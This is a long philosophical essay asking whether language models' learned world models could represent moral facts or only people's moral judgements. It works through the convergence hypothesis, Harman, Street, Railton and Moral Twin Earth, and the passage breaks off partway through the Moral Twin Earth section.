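# Do AI world models represent moral facts or only what people judge to be right?

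## What the convergence hypothesis says, and where moral judgements enter

Much of the text that language models learn from contains judgements about how people behave, as in court rulings, sermons, advice columns and arguments on internet forums. A model that predicts such text well must carry information about what people approve of and condemn. Whether it also carries information about what is right and wrong is a further question. The answer affects how far anyone could rely on a capable model for moral guidance, and the question involves an older philosophical dispute about whether there are moral facts.

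In the limiting case, a model predicts perfectly which acts people will condemn. Given a description of an act and the society where it takes place, the model outputs the exact share of that society who would call the act wrong, the reasons they would give, and how many would change their minds after hearing an argument. If nearly everyone in a society accepts slavery, the model will correctly predict that few people there will condemn the sale of a slave. Most readers today will say that the sale was still wrong. We cannot tell from the model's perfect predictions whether it represents that wrongness as well as people's judgements.

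Moral practice is what people judge, say and do about right and wrong, including how they argue and change their minds. A moral fact is what is right or wrong, if anything is, whether or not people judge it so. Moral realism is the view that moral facts exist and do not depend on what anyone thinks of them, so a whole society can be mistaken. Many philosophers reject it. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that many theorists hold that words such as "good" and "ought" are not about the world at all, and that naturalist theories, which do take these words to describe something, tend to treat the moral as derived from other facts. If there are no moral facts, the perfect predictor has nothing beyond practice to represent. If moral facts depend on what a society accepts, a complete representation of practice already includes them. So the question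 is open only for someone who thinks realism might be true.

The data-generating process is everything in the world that causes an AI model's training data to be as they are, including people's beliefs. For example, the dog, the light and the camera determine how a photograph of a dog looks. An actual theft may be one cause of a sentence condemning a theft, but the writer's anger and beliefs about property are causes too. A world model is the AI model's internal representation of this process.

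Finally, a judgement or representation tracks a fact if it would have been different had the fact been different. A working thermometer tracks the temperature, but a picture of a thermometer showing 20 degrees does not, even when it is 20 degrees. In the same way, a model's moral outputs could all be correct and still track only what people think. The difference would show in divergent cases, where what people judge to be right differs from what is right.

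### The hypothesis and its proof

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that capable models end up with a common world model. It proposes that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training objective or type of data. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall, which here stand for the data. Phillip Isola, the senior author, explained the agreement between language models and vision models in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) by saying that "they're both shadows of the same world". The name "convergence hypothesis" is more convenient and leaves out Plato's metaphysics.

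Huh and colleagues compare two models by checking which inputs each model places close together. A network turns every input into a vector, a list of numbers also called an embedding, and the inner product of two vectors measures how similar the two inputs are for that network. For each captioned picture, they find the ten nearest neighbours of the picture in a vision model and of the caption in a language model, then count how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. Over 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the average overlap rose as the language models got better at predicting text. Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best one. Networks also tend to fit data in simple ways, which further narrows the set of representations they might learn.

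Huh and colleagues give a short proof about what the models are supposed to converge on, which they offer as one candidate formalisation among others. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of discrete events z₁, z₂, …, z_T, together called Z, drawn from an unknown probability distribution P(Z). An event can be the state of the world at a moment, or any variable that indexes observations and has no further physical meaning. Events are seen only through an observation function, which turns each one into a measurement such as an arrangement of pixels or a string of words. The function is deterministic and one-to-one, so the same event always yields the same observation and different events yield different ones.

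Now consider a contrastive learner, a system that receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether the two members of a pair occurred close together in time or whether somebody drew them independently at random. Pairs of the first kind turn up with the probability P(a, b) that a and b fall within the same window. Pairs of the second kind turn up with probability P(a) × P(b). The odds that a given pair is genuine are therefore proportional to the ratio of these two numbers, and the logarithm of the ratio has a standard name, pointwise mutual information:

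PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) ]

PMI is zero when two things occur together as often as they would by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they occur together less often. The learner estimates the log odds with the inner product of two vectors. If it has enough data and the world is smooth enough for suitable vectors to exist, it learns an embedding in which similarity equals PMI plus a constant that is the same for every pair.

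So far the argument covers only observations, and the one-to-one assumption extends it to the events behind them. If each picture corresponds to exactly one event, and so does each caption, then pictures and captions are just different labels for events, and relabelling does not change probabilities. The PMI of two pictures therefore equals the PMI of the two matching captions, and both equal the PMI of the underlying events. A learner that has seen only pictures will arrive at the same similarities as one that has read only text.

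Huh and colleagues tried this on colours. They counted how often colours occur near one another in a standard set of small photographs, derived an embedding from the counts, and compared it with the layout of colour words in language models. The two arrangements roughly agreed, and both resembled how people perceive differences between colours.

### What the proof assumes

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations are not one-to-one. They ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Where two kinds of data carry different information, they expect the shared information to limit how closely models can agree. The proof is also limited to contrastive learners, whereas language models mostly learn by predicting the next word. For language models, they cite other work suggesting that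 predictive training also picks up co-occurrence relations.

The second example, which a reviewer supplied, is a moral and political conviction. The best evidence that models learn about the world, rather than the quirks of a dataset, is agreement between models trained on different kinds of data. Models trained on the same data may agree simply because they have become better at capturing its quirks, as Quanta Magazine notes. But pictures carry little of what people believe about free speech or usury, so any moral content in the shared model must have come largely from text that people wrote.

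Alignment between language and vision models rises with capability but reaches only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a large difference that still needs explaining.

If the convergence hypothesis is right and models approach an accurate model of reality, they should produce fewer false statements as they grow, provided the training data are a sufficiently complete and diverse set of measurements. The prediction about bias is more modest, namely that larger models should exaggerate the biases in their data less and so reflect them more accurately. Applied to morality, this means larger models should record moral practice more accurately, prejudices included. The prediction about false statements would apply to morality only if the data contained measurements of moral facts that could reveal a mistaken judgement. A false report that a bridge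 is open conflicts with photographs of the bridge, but it is much less clear what a mistaken moral judgement conflicts with, apart from other people's judgements.

### Judgements as events

When a magistrate fines a trader, a congregation expels a moneylender or a columnist calls a tax cut shameful, the act of judging is an event or part of one. Such acts therefore belong in Z, and P(Z) covers how often they accompany theft, lending or apologies. If the convergence hypothesis is correct, capable models will represent moral practice, because that practice is part of what generates their data. Even this could make the models useful to historians and anthropologists.

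The rightness of the acts people judge has no comparable place of its own in P(Z). We can describe each event by its non-moral circumstances n (who did what to whom, and what came of it) and the judgements j that people made about it. P(Z) is then a distribution over combinations of n and j. Two philosophers who agree about every n and every j, and disagree only about which acts were right, will assign the same probability to every text and every photograph, so no amount of training data will favour one view over the other. This argument assumes that an act's rightness is not one of the causes of people's judgements about it, an assumption some realists reject.

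A realist can also reply by appealing to supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral respect. Most philosophers on either side accept this principle. If it is true, rightness is some function of n, and since n is in Z, a model that represents Z completely has all the information it needs to work out what is right. This is correct, but the same holds for every function of n, including countless functions of no moral interest. Of these functions, the data are enough to identify the one from circumstances to what people judge, but identifying the one from circumstances to what is right requires something that is not in the formalism.

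Ramidi and Scharp challenge the same point by looking at language. They object that much writing does not record observations. The word "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in an English embedding, and its Portuguese counterpart sits near "serpente" and "monstro", although there were no dragons for writers to observe. This kind of shared structure requires only shared habits of speech and thought. They think different embeddings agree because people created all the data, and the data reflect patterns in how people experience the world. "Wrong" might refer to something real, as "dog" does, or it might be like "dragon", and its position among other words would look equally orderly in either case. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue more generally that similarity between models cannot by itself determine what a representation is about.

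### An example: charging interest

A small calculation shows how the embedding follows the practice. Two invented corpora, one old and one modern, each contain 1,000 windows of text. In each corpus, the word "wrong" occurs in 200 windows and the phrase "charging interest" in 50. If the word and the phrase occurred independently, we would expect them to appear together in 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 10 windows.

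In the old corpus, "charging interest" and "wrong" occur together in 40 windows, 4 times as many as chance would give, so the PMI is ln 4 = 1.39. In the modern corpus they occur together in 5, which gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. A learner of the kind in the proof would place the two expressions close together after reading the first corpus and well apart after reading the second. Both embeddings would fully meet the proof's standard, since each reproduces the statistics of its source. If the corpora are pooled, the expressions occur together in 45 of 2,000 windows where chance would give 20. The PMI is then 0.81, a value between the two that matches neither society. A more capable model would distinguish the periods and represent both practices correctly.

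Counting words is a crude way to detect condemnation. A window containing "there is nothing wrong with charging interest" counts towards the association between "wrong" and charging interest. Language models take in the whole sentence and would detect condemnation more accurately, but this would only make them better at identifying the writer's view.

The realist can deny that the example shows morality changing with opinion, because the circumstances of lending changed too. A loan to a neighbour whose harvest has failed, from the only person in the village with grain to spare, is a different act from a mortgage that a regulated bank offers in competition with others. Perhaps it was always wrong to profit from desperation, but never wrong to charge for credit as such. The example's figures would be consistent with this if, say, all 50 loans in the old corpus went to borrowers in desperate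 need and only 5 of the modern ones did.

| Corpus and kind of loan | Windows with "charging interest" | Also containing "wrong" | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, borrowers in need | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1.39 |
| Modern, all loans | 50 | 5 | 10 | −0.69 |
| Modern, borrowers in need | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Modern, other loans | 45 | 1 | 9 | −2.20 |

The mix of loans changed, but the association with "wrong" stayed the same for loans to borrowers in similar situations. A model detailed enough to represent the borrower's situation would show this, and a realist could reasonably count it as evidence that people's judgements respond to something more stable than fashion.

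A constant figure would not establish that the judgements are correct, because a prejudice that lasted for centuries would produce the same figure. If only 1 of the 5 modern windows about needy borrowers had contained "wrong", the PMI for that row would have been zero. The realist would then have to hold that at least one of the two societies had misjudged the same kind of act, and nothing in either embedding would show which.

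### How the hypothesis stands in 2026

Closer examination of the evidence for convergence has since led to a narrower hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Wider networks have longer vectors, which produce more agreement by chance. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times, measure how high the score gets on the shuffled data, and count only the amount by which the real score exceeds that level.

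After this correction, the correlation between capability and linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall geometry of two embeddings, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap of nearest neighbours, the measure Huh and colleagues had relied on, stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs they represent as close to each other, and they describe this as refining the original hypothesis.

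*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models come to share which things are related, and much less how closely. On this view, the contrast between local and global structure puts the difference in the wrong place. The researchers connected all the items in each embedding by the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. The tree is a global property, and it converged too, with all 204 pairs of vision and language models agreeing beyond chance after correction. Agreement faded when the lengths of the links also had to match. Under a fairly strict requirement, only about 6 per cent of the original score was left, both for near neighbours and for the spanning tree. The PMI proof, by contrast, predicts agreement on the sizes of the similarities.

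Both studies used the same 1,024 pictures and captions as the original work. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such a small set can reveal only coarse agreement, because two models may pick the same neighbour when nothing better is available. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models working on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The upward trend with capability also levelled off for recent models on reasoning benchmarks. Broad categories still matched, but moral questions often depend on small differences between acts in the same broad category, such as the two loans in the table. In a separate test on image captions, six language models ordered the items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94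 to 0.98. Close agreement among language models about fine moral distinctions would therefore be unsurprising, and weak evidence of anything beyond the text they share.

Work on why models converge has, if anything, weakened the case that convergence depends on an outside world. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) invented pairs of artificial languages, each generated by a hierarchy of rules. The languages in a pair share the upper, abstract rules but differ in the lower ones, which govern vocabulary and surface form. Networks trained on both languages, whether jointly or separately, developed similar representations of translated sentences, most strongly in the middle layers, as happens with real languages. The explanation is that the best way to predict the next word is to infer the hidden abstract levels, which both languages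 share. The sentences are generated by a grammar and don't describe anything, yet the networks converge just as they would if the sentences described a world. If moral discourse in different languages has a common abstract structure, models should find that structure whether or not it corresponds to moral facts.

A smaller study of four models points in a similar direction. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts linked by topic clustered reliably in three of the four models, whereas true synonyms in different wording did so in only one. For most of the models, this looks more like shared statistics about which words occur together than a shared grasp of meaning, though the study leaves the question open.

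Models can also encode a problem in similar ways but process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The models' representations were much more similar before that point (mean CKA of 0.875) than after it (0.274). Usama and Chang infer that the models take in problems in a shared way but differ in how they reason about them.

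The absolute figures warrant caution because Usama and Chang used linear CKA without correcting for chance. In their own control experiment, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the trained networks' 0.612. The drop between the two stages is harder to dismiss, since a network of this type has the same width throughout, so a change in width can't explain it. But the drop is a difference between internal states, and describing it as a difference in reasoning is an interpretation.

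Usama and Chang's most awkward finding for moral questions is that the models were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, but the pattern held for the truthfulness problems, which test whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. Usama and Chang warn that convergence "may reflect shared failure modes rather than shared truth". For a misconception about science, an answer key shows which has occurred, but a moral misconception that nearly everyone held would be in the answer key too.

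## Harman's burning cat: do moral facts help to explain moral judgements?

The argument that training data cannot favour one view of rightness over another assumes that an act's rightness is not among the causes of people's judgements about it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the classic defence of a closely related claim in *Ethics and observation* (1977), and realists have been answering it ever since.

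### The cat and the proton

Harman begins with a doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle that one should always prefer more survivors. But the same principle implies that the doctor should cut up a healthy patient and give the organs to five dying people. Hardly anyone accepts that, so the principle seems to fail the test. But we have only compared the principle with our feelings about an imagined case. Physicists can run real experiments as well as thought experiments, and Harman asks whether anything similar is possible in ethics.

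Suppose you turn a corner and see some children pour petrol over a cat and set fire to it. You see at once that this is wrong, without having to work it out. Harman is willing to call this an observation. It depends on beliefs you already hold, but so does every observation. To see that children are burning a cat, you need to know a good deal about children, cats and fire.

A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave such trails, and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain this thought, we would mention the physicist's scientific training and beliefs about the apparatus, but also the proton, which caused the trail. Harman says that if the training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence that a proton had passed. To explain the onlooker's judgement about the cat, we need to mention the children, the petrol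 and the flames, as well as the onlooker's moral sensibility, which may come from upbringing. Adding that the act really was wrong does not seem to improve the explanation.

"Observation" can mean either what someone observes or the event of observing it. A principle against causing needless suffering may well explain why burning the cat was wrong, but Harman argues that it does not explain why the onlooker came to think so. Imagining perverse children who burn the cat precisely because it is wrong does not change this, since their belief that it is wrong would explain what they do.

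Harman does not conclude that nothing is morally wrong. We have evidence for facts about the average American, even though they never explain what we observe of any particular American, because we can define them in terms of facts about Americans. Colours are a harder case. Physics might explain colour vision without mentioning colours, but in practice we still say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Moral facts might also reduce to other facts, perhaps about interests and social roles. Harman worries that nobody can state this reduction precisely, and that moral facts, unlike colours, never seem useful for explaining anyone's observations even in practice. Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that Harman later defended a reduction.

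Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, states the demand more exactly: our belief in a supposed moral fact is credible if and only if the fact helps to explain why somebody holds a moral belief. A realist can try to meet the demand or argue that we may know some moral facts even if they explain nothing.

### The argument from equal likelihood

Harman's argument has a direct counterpart for a model that learns from text. Let S be the natural features of a case (the "non-moral circumstances" of the previous section), C the culture and psychology of the person judging, and J the judgement. Let M be the moral fact, with M = g(S), where g maps the natural features of any case to whether the act was wrong.

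Writing M as a function of S alone builds in supervenience, since cases with the same S must have the same M. S may include people's attitudes, since what the children intended or whether a victim consented can matter. A realist denies only that an act's wrongness depends on whether anyone thinks it is wrong.

Even a very simple S leaves many candidates for g. If S consisted of just three yes-or-no features, such as whether the act causes pain, whether it serves a purpose and whether the victim consented, there would be 8 kinds of case and 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Most of these would be absurd, including one on which nothing is ever wrong. Real cases have far more features, so they allow far more functions.

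If J depends only on S and C, the probability of a corpus D of cases and judgements is

P(D | g) = P(s₁, c₁) × P(j₁ | s₁, c₁) × P(s₂, c₂) × P(j₂ | s₂, c₂) × …

This formula treats the cases as independent, although people copy one another's judgements. A more realistic formula would include the copying, but g would still not appear on the right-hand side, so every g gives the corpus the same probability. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the data multiplies the odds between any two candidates by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1, so the odds don't change. Someone who starts with odds of nine to one that cruelty to animals is wrong, against the view that only harm to people can be wrong, will have the same odds after learning who judged what in every text ever written. An argument in one of those texts might persuade this reader, but it would do so by giving a reason, not by adding evidence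 of what somebody thought.

For comparison, suppose that a trail appears nine times in ten when a proton passes and once in a hundred when none does, and that physicists report a proton exactly when they see a trail. A report is 90 times as likely when a proton passes as when none does. A large enough archive of such reports, with records of how the physicists set up the apparatus, could overturn almost any initial opinion about protons.

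Judgements may still be related to moral facts. If causing pointless pain is what makes an act wrong, and people condemn acts that cause pointless pain, J and M will agree most of the time, because S influences both. But we can calculate how well they agree only after choosing a g.

### Would the onlooker have judged differently?

The best-known reply to Harman comes from Nicholas Sturgeon, who proposed a test for whether an assumption is relevant to explaining a fact. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, an assumption is completely irrelevant only if the fact would still have held, and been no harder to explain, had the assumption been false. In Harman's case, the test asks whether the onlooker would still have condemned the children if they had not been acting wrongly. By supervenience, the moral fact cannot change unless some non-moral fact changes too. For the act not to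 be wrong, the children would have to be doing something else, such as pouring water on the cat to clean its fur, and then the onlooker would probably not have condemned them. The judgement therefore depends on the moral fact.

Sturgeon treats this as an empirical question. An onlooker who dislikes children and thinks that any fun they have must be mischief would have condemned the washing too, so the wrongness would not explain that onlooker's judgement. But many people's judgements would pass the test. This helps the realist, because it shows that a moral fact can help to explain what people think without being an extra force acting on the brain.

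It does much less to help a model choose between rival accounts of g. On account A, it is wrong to make an animal suffer without a good reason, and producing food is a good reason. On account B, it is wrong whatever the reason. Under either account, the children would have done nothing wrong had they washed the cat gently, and the onlooker would not have condemned them, so both accounts pass. They differ over a farmer who slaughters a pig. Where most people eat meat, most will not condemn the farmer, so their judgements track the moral facts about pigs if A is correct but not if B is. A defender of B will say that most people are mistaken about pigs, as many vegetarians do.

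We could try to break the tie by assuming that people are usually right. Suppose each judgement matches the moral fact with probability r, independently of the others. Now the probability of the corpus does depend on g. If A agrees with people's judgements in 80 cases out of 100 and B in 70, the data multiply the odds in favour of A by

(r / (1 − r))¹⁰

With r = 0.8, this is about a million. With r = 0.5 it is 1, and with r = 0.2 the same data favour B by a million to one. We cannot learn r from the corpus, because any account with reliability r gives every corpus the same probability as the exactly opposite account with reliability 1 − r. Even if we assume that r is high, the account that does best is the one that agrees with people in all 100 cases, so the assumption only leads us back to moral practice.

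*Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) gives a more ordinary example. A woman thinks that justice requires equal pay for equal work and that her salary is unjust. If she would change her mind about her salary on learning that her colleagues earn the same, she can reasonably say that she believes it is unjust only because it is unjust. She could still be mistaken about what justice requires. Sayre-McCord accepts that any check on whether a belief is sensitive to the truth relies on a view of what the truth is, and adds that the same is true of non-moral beliefs.

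A stricter version of the test supposes that every natural fact had been the same but burning the cat had not been wrong. The onlooker would still have condemned it. Sturgeon answers with a similar comparison, that a physicist with a wildly mistaken theory would also have thought "proton" on seeing a trail that something else had caused. I think most readers will find this a fair reply to a general sceptic, because both observers rely on background beliefs that could be false.

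The comparison is less convincing for a learner that has only data. Rival theories of particles make different predictions elsewhere, such as how a trail will bend in a magnetic field, so more photographs can count against a mistaken theory. Accounts A and B predict the same photographs. A realist who wants their predictions to differ has to find moral facts that affect something besides people's moral judgements.

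### Does injustice cause unrest?

Sturgeon thought there were such effects. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) quotes him suggesting that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helps to explain why widespread moral opposition to it arose when and where it did. Cline lists similar claims from other realists, such as that honesty creates trust and that racial oppression caused political instability in apartheid South Africa.

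Critics answer that the explanation lies in what people perceive. On this view, you trust people because they seem honest, whether or not they are. The objection is reasonable but does not always succeed. The obvious explanation for why so many people thought there was racial oppression in South Africa is that there was.

Cline has a different objection. Words such as "kind" and "oppressive" may only describe, without being evaluative in meaning, and convey approval or disapproval because speakers and listeners happen to share certain attitudes. If so, oppression can cause protests without wrongness causing anything. A model could then represent oppression in great detail, and predict its effects, while representing nothing about wrongness except that people usually judge oppression to be wrong.

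*Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) gives the most developed proposal, starting with a roof that collapsed under snow. We might explain the collapse by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker. This "ought" explains something because everyone building a roof wants it to stay up, and roofs that aren't built as this goal requires tend to fall down. Railton thinks that moral standards can work similarly. In his account, an arrangement is right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that heavily discounts some group's interests departs from this standard, and so builds up a potential for unrest.

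Railton imagines a society that all its members believe to be just, although it neglects the interests of some. Morale may sink and authority may weaken well before anyone concludes that the society is unjust, and these troubles may help to explain why people eventually reach that conclusion. The potential for unrest may also stay hidden for a long time because the neglected group is scattered, fears repression or has learned not to want what it lacks. Railton acknowledges that plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years.

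This suggests a test. Let U be unrest, A the extent to which a society actually discounts some people's interests, B the extent to which its members believe it unjust, and K other conditions such as repression. The test is whether A still helps to predict U once B and K are known, that is, whether P(U | A, B, K) differs from P(U | B, K). Imagine 100 districts with equally harsh policing, where a fifth of the people in each think the social order unjust. Records of diet, wages and mortality show that 50 of the districts badly neglect their labourers. If 20 of those districts see unrest over the next decade, against 5 of the others, then actual neglect helps to predict unrest even when perceived injustice is held fixed. If 10 districts in each group see unrest, it doesn't. Railton supports the theory with broad historical patterns, such as the spread of moral concern beyond the tribe, but doesn't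 offer a comparison of this kind, and says he is not competent to judge how good the theory is.

A positive result would matter for the convergence hypothesis, since representing how far a society neglects people's interests, and not only how far people complain about it, would then help a model predict history. But both sides in a dispute about justice could accept the result. Hungry people may riot because they are hungry, and someone who thinks that justice consists in obeying tradition can agree that neglect leads to riots while denying that neglect is unjust. The test would show that a natural property has effects, but we could call that property injustice only if we had already chosen a g.

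It would be strange to choose between rival accounts of injustice by how well they predict unrest. Railton notes that long-suffering groups often act only when someone threatens their customary entitlements, so a breach of custom might predict revolts better than neglect does. Children and future generations cannot organise, and Railton says that their interests come to count only because other people identify with them. The same is true of the cat. A measure of injustice that relied on unrest would miss wrongs done to anyone who cannot fight back. In a footnote, Railton concedes that accounts this general cannot separate close rivals, such as a theory of maximising total good and one that gives some weight to its distribution.

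### Evolution and the third factor

The argument so far takes C as given, but culture and psychology have causes too. If moral facts helped to shape human psychology over many generations, they would have left traces in C, and the corpus might favour one g after all. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot assume moral facts had this influence.

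Street starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to survive, to favour their own children over strangers and to return help. Creatures who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. Street suggests that selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's tendency to groom another in return for a favour, and that these strongly influenced the moral judgements people make today. Street doesn't claim that specific moral judgements are hereditary. If we had evolved like lions, males might feel that killing another male's offspring was sometimes called for. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and offers the argument conditionally.

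A realist has to explain how selection's influence on our values relates to moral facts. If there is no relation, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tide steer the boat, which might reach the island but only by luck. If selection has distorted all our values, we can't rely on careful reflection to correct them, because we would be assessing some distorted values in the light of others.

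Our ancestors may instead have benefited from perceiving moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that it is a poor scientific hypothesis. On her rival adaptive link account, certain judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce because of the behaviour they caused. Just as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, judging that one should return a favour leads to cooperation, whether or not the judgement is true. The adaptive link account is simpler because it does not need independent moral truths. If it is right, the origin of C does not depend on g any more than J does, and the likelihoods remain equal.

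Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to tracking theories all fail. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser take a more naturalistic approach, on which moral facts are largely facts about cooperation and people's moral beliefs partly track them. That would make moral facts part of the causal history of C, though someone who thinks morality is about more than cooperation will dispute the identification, just as with Railton's. Even if Street's argument works, it establishes only that either realism is false or our moral judgements are unreliable, as noted in a handout from Harvard University. A realist could accept that our moral judgements are unreliable, but would then have little reason to look to a model of human judgement for moral guidance.

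The philosopher David Enoch accepts that basic moral truths cause nothing and are independent of us, but he thinks realists can still explain why our moral beliefs correlate with them. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) proposes that a third factor, survival, explains the correlation. On his account, natural selection made us value what helps us survive, and survival is at least somewhat good or tends to bring good things with it. Our beliefs and the moral truths therefore roughly agree without any information passing from one to the other. The agreement can be quite loose, since no realist thinks people are always right about morality.

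The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth, that survival is good, to explain how we come to believe moral truths. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, reports that sceptics regard all such explanations as question-begging, while some defenders find this acceptable because we also rely on our senses to explain why our senses are reliable. Lutz thinks the deeper problem is that knowing something requires believing it because it is true, and that beliefs about the kind of moral facts Enoch accepts cannot meet this condition.

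The complaint is decisive for choosing between accounts of g, whether or not it succeeds against Enoch. Someone who holds that loyalty to kin is good in itself can argue that because selection favoured loyalty and loyalty is good, we are reliable about it. Someone who thinks that only impartial concern is good will pick a different third factor, or will say that selection misled us about kin. Each explanation works if its moral assumption is true, and all of them fit the same evolutionary record. If Enoch's reply succeeds, it explains how people could have true moral beliefs, but it isn't meant to supply data that would persuade someone whose moral beliefs differ.

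### Inherited moral knowledge

Most of us have never seen a vapour trail in a cloud chamber. We know about protons from people who have, or from people who learned from them. A language model can learn the same things from physics textbooks, because the textbooks would have been different if the physics had been different. Similarly, if human judgements track moral facts, by whatever route, a model that represents those judgements accurately may track moral facts indirectly.

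The equal-likelihood argument shows that a corpus gives no evidence for one g over another, but a model might still end up with the correct g because the people it learned from already had it. The same could be true of a child who grows up among people with sound moral views and never asks whether they are sound. But neither the child nor the model can use those people's judgements alone to check whether the views are correct.

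How much a better model helps depends on how reliable people are. Consider yes-or-no moral questions on which people are right with probability h, and a model that predicts people's answers correctly with probability a. If the model's errors are unrelated to people's errors, the model's answer is morally correct with probability

a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

because two errors cancel out.

| How often people are right | Model predicts people 70% of the time | 90% of the time | Always |
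|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 34% | 30% |

On questions that people mostly get right, a more accurate model of people is a better moral guide, but only until it is as reliable as they are. On questions where people do no better than chance, a more accurate model is no better as a guide. Where most people are wrong, as a realist will say most people once were about slavery, a more accurate model is a worse guide. The corpus doesn't show which row of the table applies to a given question.

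A model could do better than the individuals it learned from by pooling their judgements. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But pooling cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares, and Street's argument is about influences on the whole species.

A model also doesn't have to reproduce the average opinion. One that represents C separately from S can estimate what people would judge under other conditions, for instance if they were well informed and had nothing to gain. This would remove some errors, such as those of a slaveholder who has never met a free Black person or who depends on slave labour for an income. But many conditions are possible. A pious judge, a sympathetic judge and a strictly impartial judge may disagree about the farmer's pig even when they all know the facts,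 and deciding which of them judges best is itself a moral question.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, holds that the ethics of present AI systems merely reflects the moral principles of their makers and sometimes their users. Even if that is true, the systems' ethics could be sound if those principles are. Lu contrasts these systems with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but later versions learned by playing against themselves and found strategies that professionals then adopted. The rules of Go determine who has won regardless of what any player thinks of the moves, so a program can discover that a move every expert recommends is a bad one. AI systems have no such independent test for moral judgements. If a model predicts that people will approve of slaughtering the pig, and they do, we can be certain only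 that the prediction was correct, not that the slaughter is right.

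## Moral Twin Earth: what is a representation of "wrong" about?

People can talk about something while being badly mistaken about it. Physicists who followed Newton had false beliefs about space and time, but the philosopher Richard Boyd holds that they were still talking about mass and energy. If "wrong" works the same way, people who approved of slavery meant the same thing by the word as slavery's opponents did, but misapplied it. A model that learned the word from them might then represent wrongness, even if it also learned their mistaken judgements. Whether it does depends on what makes a word, or a state inside a model, stand for one thing rather than another.

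### How a moral word could get its reference from causes

Boyd thinks that moral facts are natural facts, which people can investigate much as they investigate the rest of nature. A familiar objection is that no definition of "good" in natural terms seems correct, since we can sensibly ask of any natural property whether things that have it are good. Boyd compares moral words with words like "water". Water is H₂O, although nobody could have discovered this by thinking about what "water" means.

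The comparison draws on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes and taps looks just like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. People there call it "water". Intuitively, their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even if speakers on both planets would describe the liquid in the same way. The reference differs because different substances led the two communities to use the word.

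Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote the general theory of reference that Boyd extends to moral words. On this theory, a word refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include using rough methods to recognise instances, passing on true beliefs, and deferring to experts. Horgan and Timmons read Boyd as holding that a moral word refers to the one natural property that "causally regulates" its use.

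Boyd's theory of reference would give the realist a way round the argument that a corpus cannot favour one function from circumstances to rightness over another. The theory selects the function, so the corpus does not have to. The property that regulates people's use of "wrong" also helps cause what they write, so a good model of the data-generating process would probably represent it.

### Two communities that seem to disagree

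Horgan and Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth to show that this theory fails for moral words. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes two communities, C on Earth and D on Moral Twin Earth. Both use "good", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate people and actions, usually act on these judgements, and give them special weight in deciding what to do. But people in C call an act wrong when another available act would have produced more happiness overall, while people in D call an act wrong when they could not will everyone to act on the same principle. In the thought experiment, these two properties regulate the use of "wrong" in C and D respectively.

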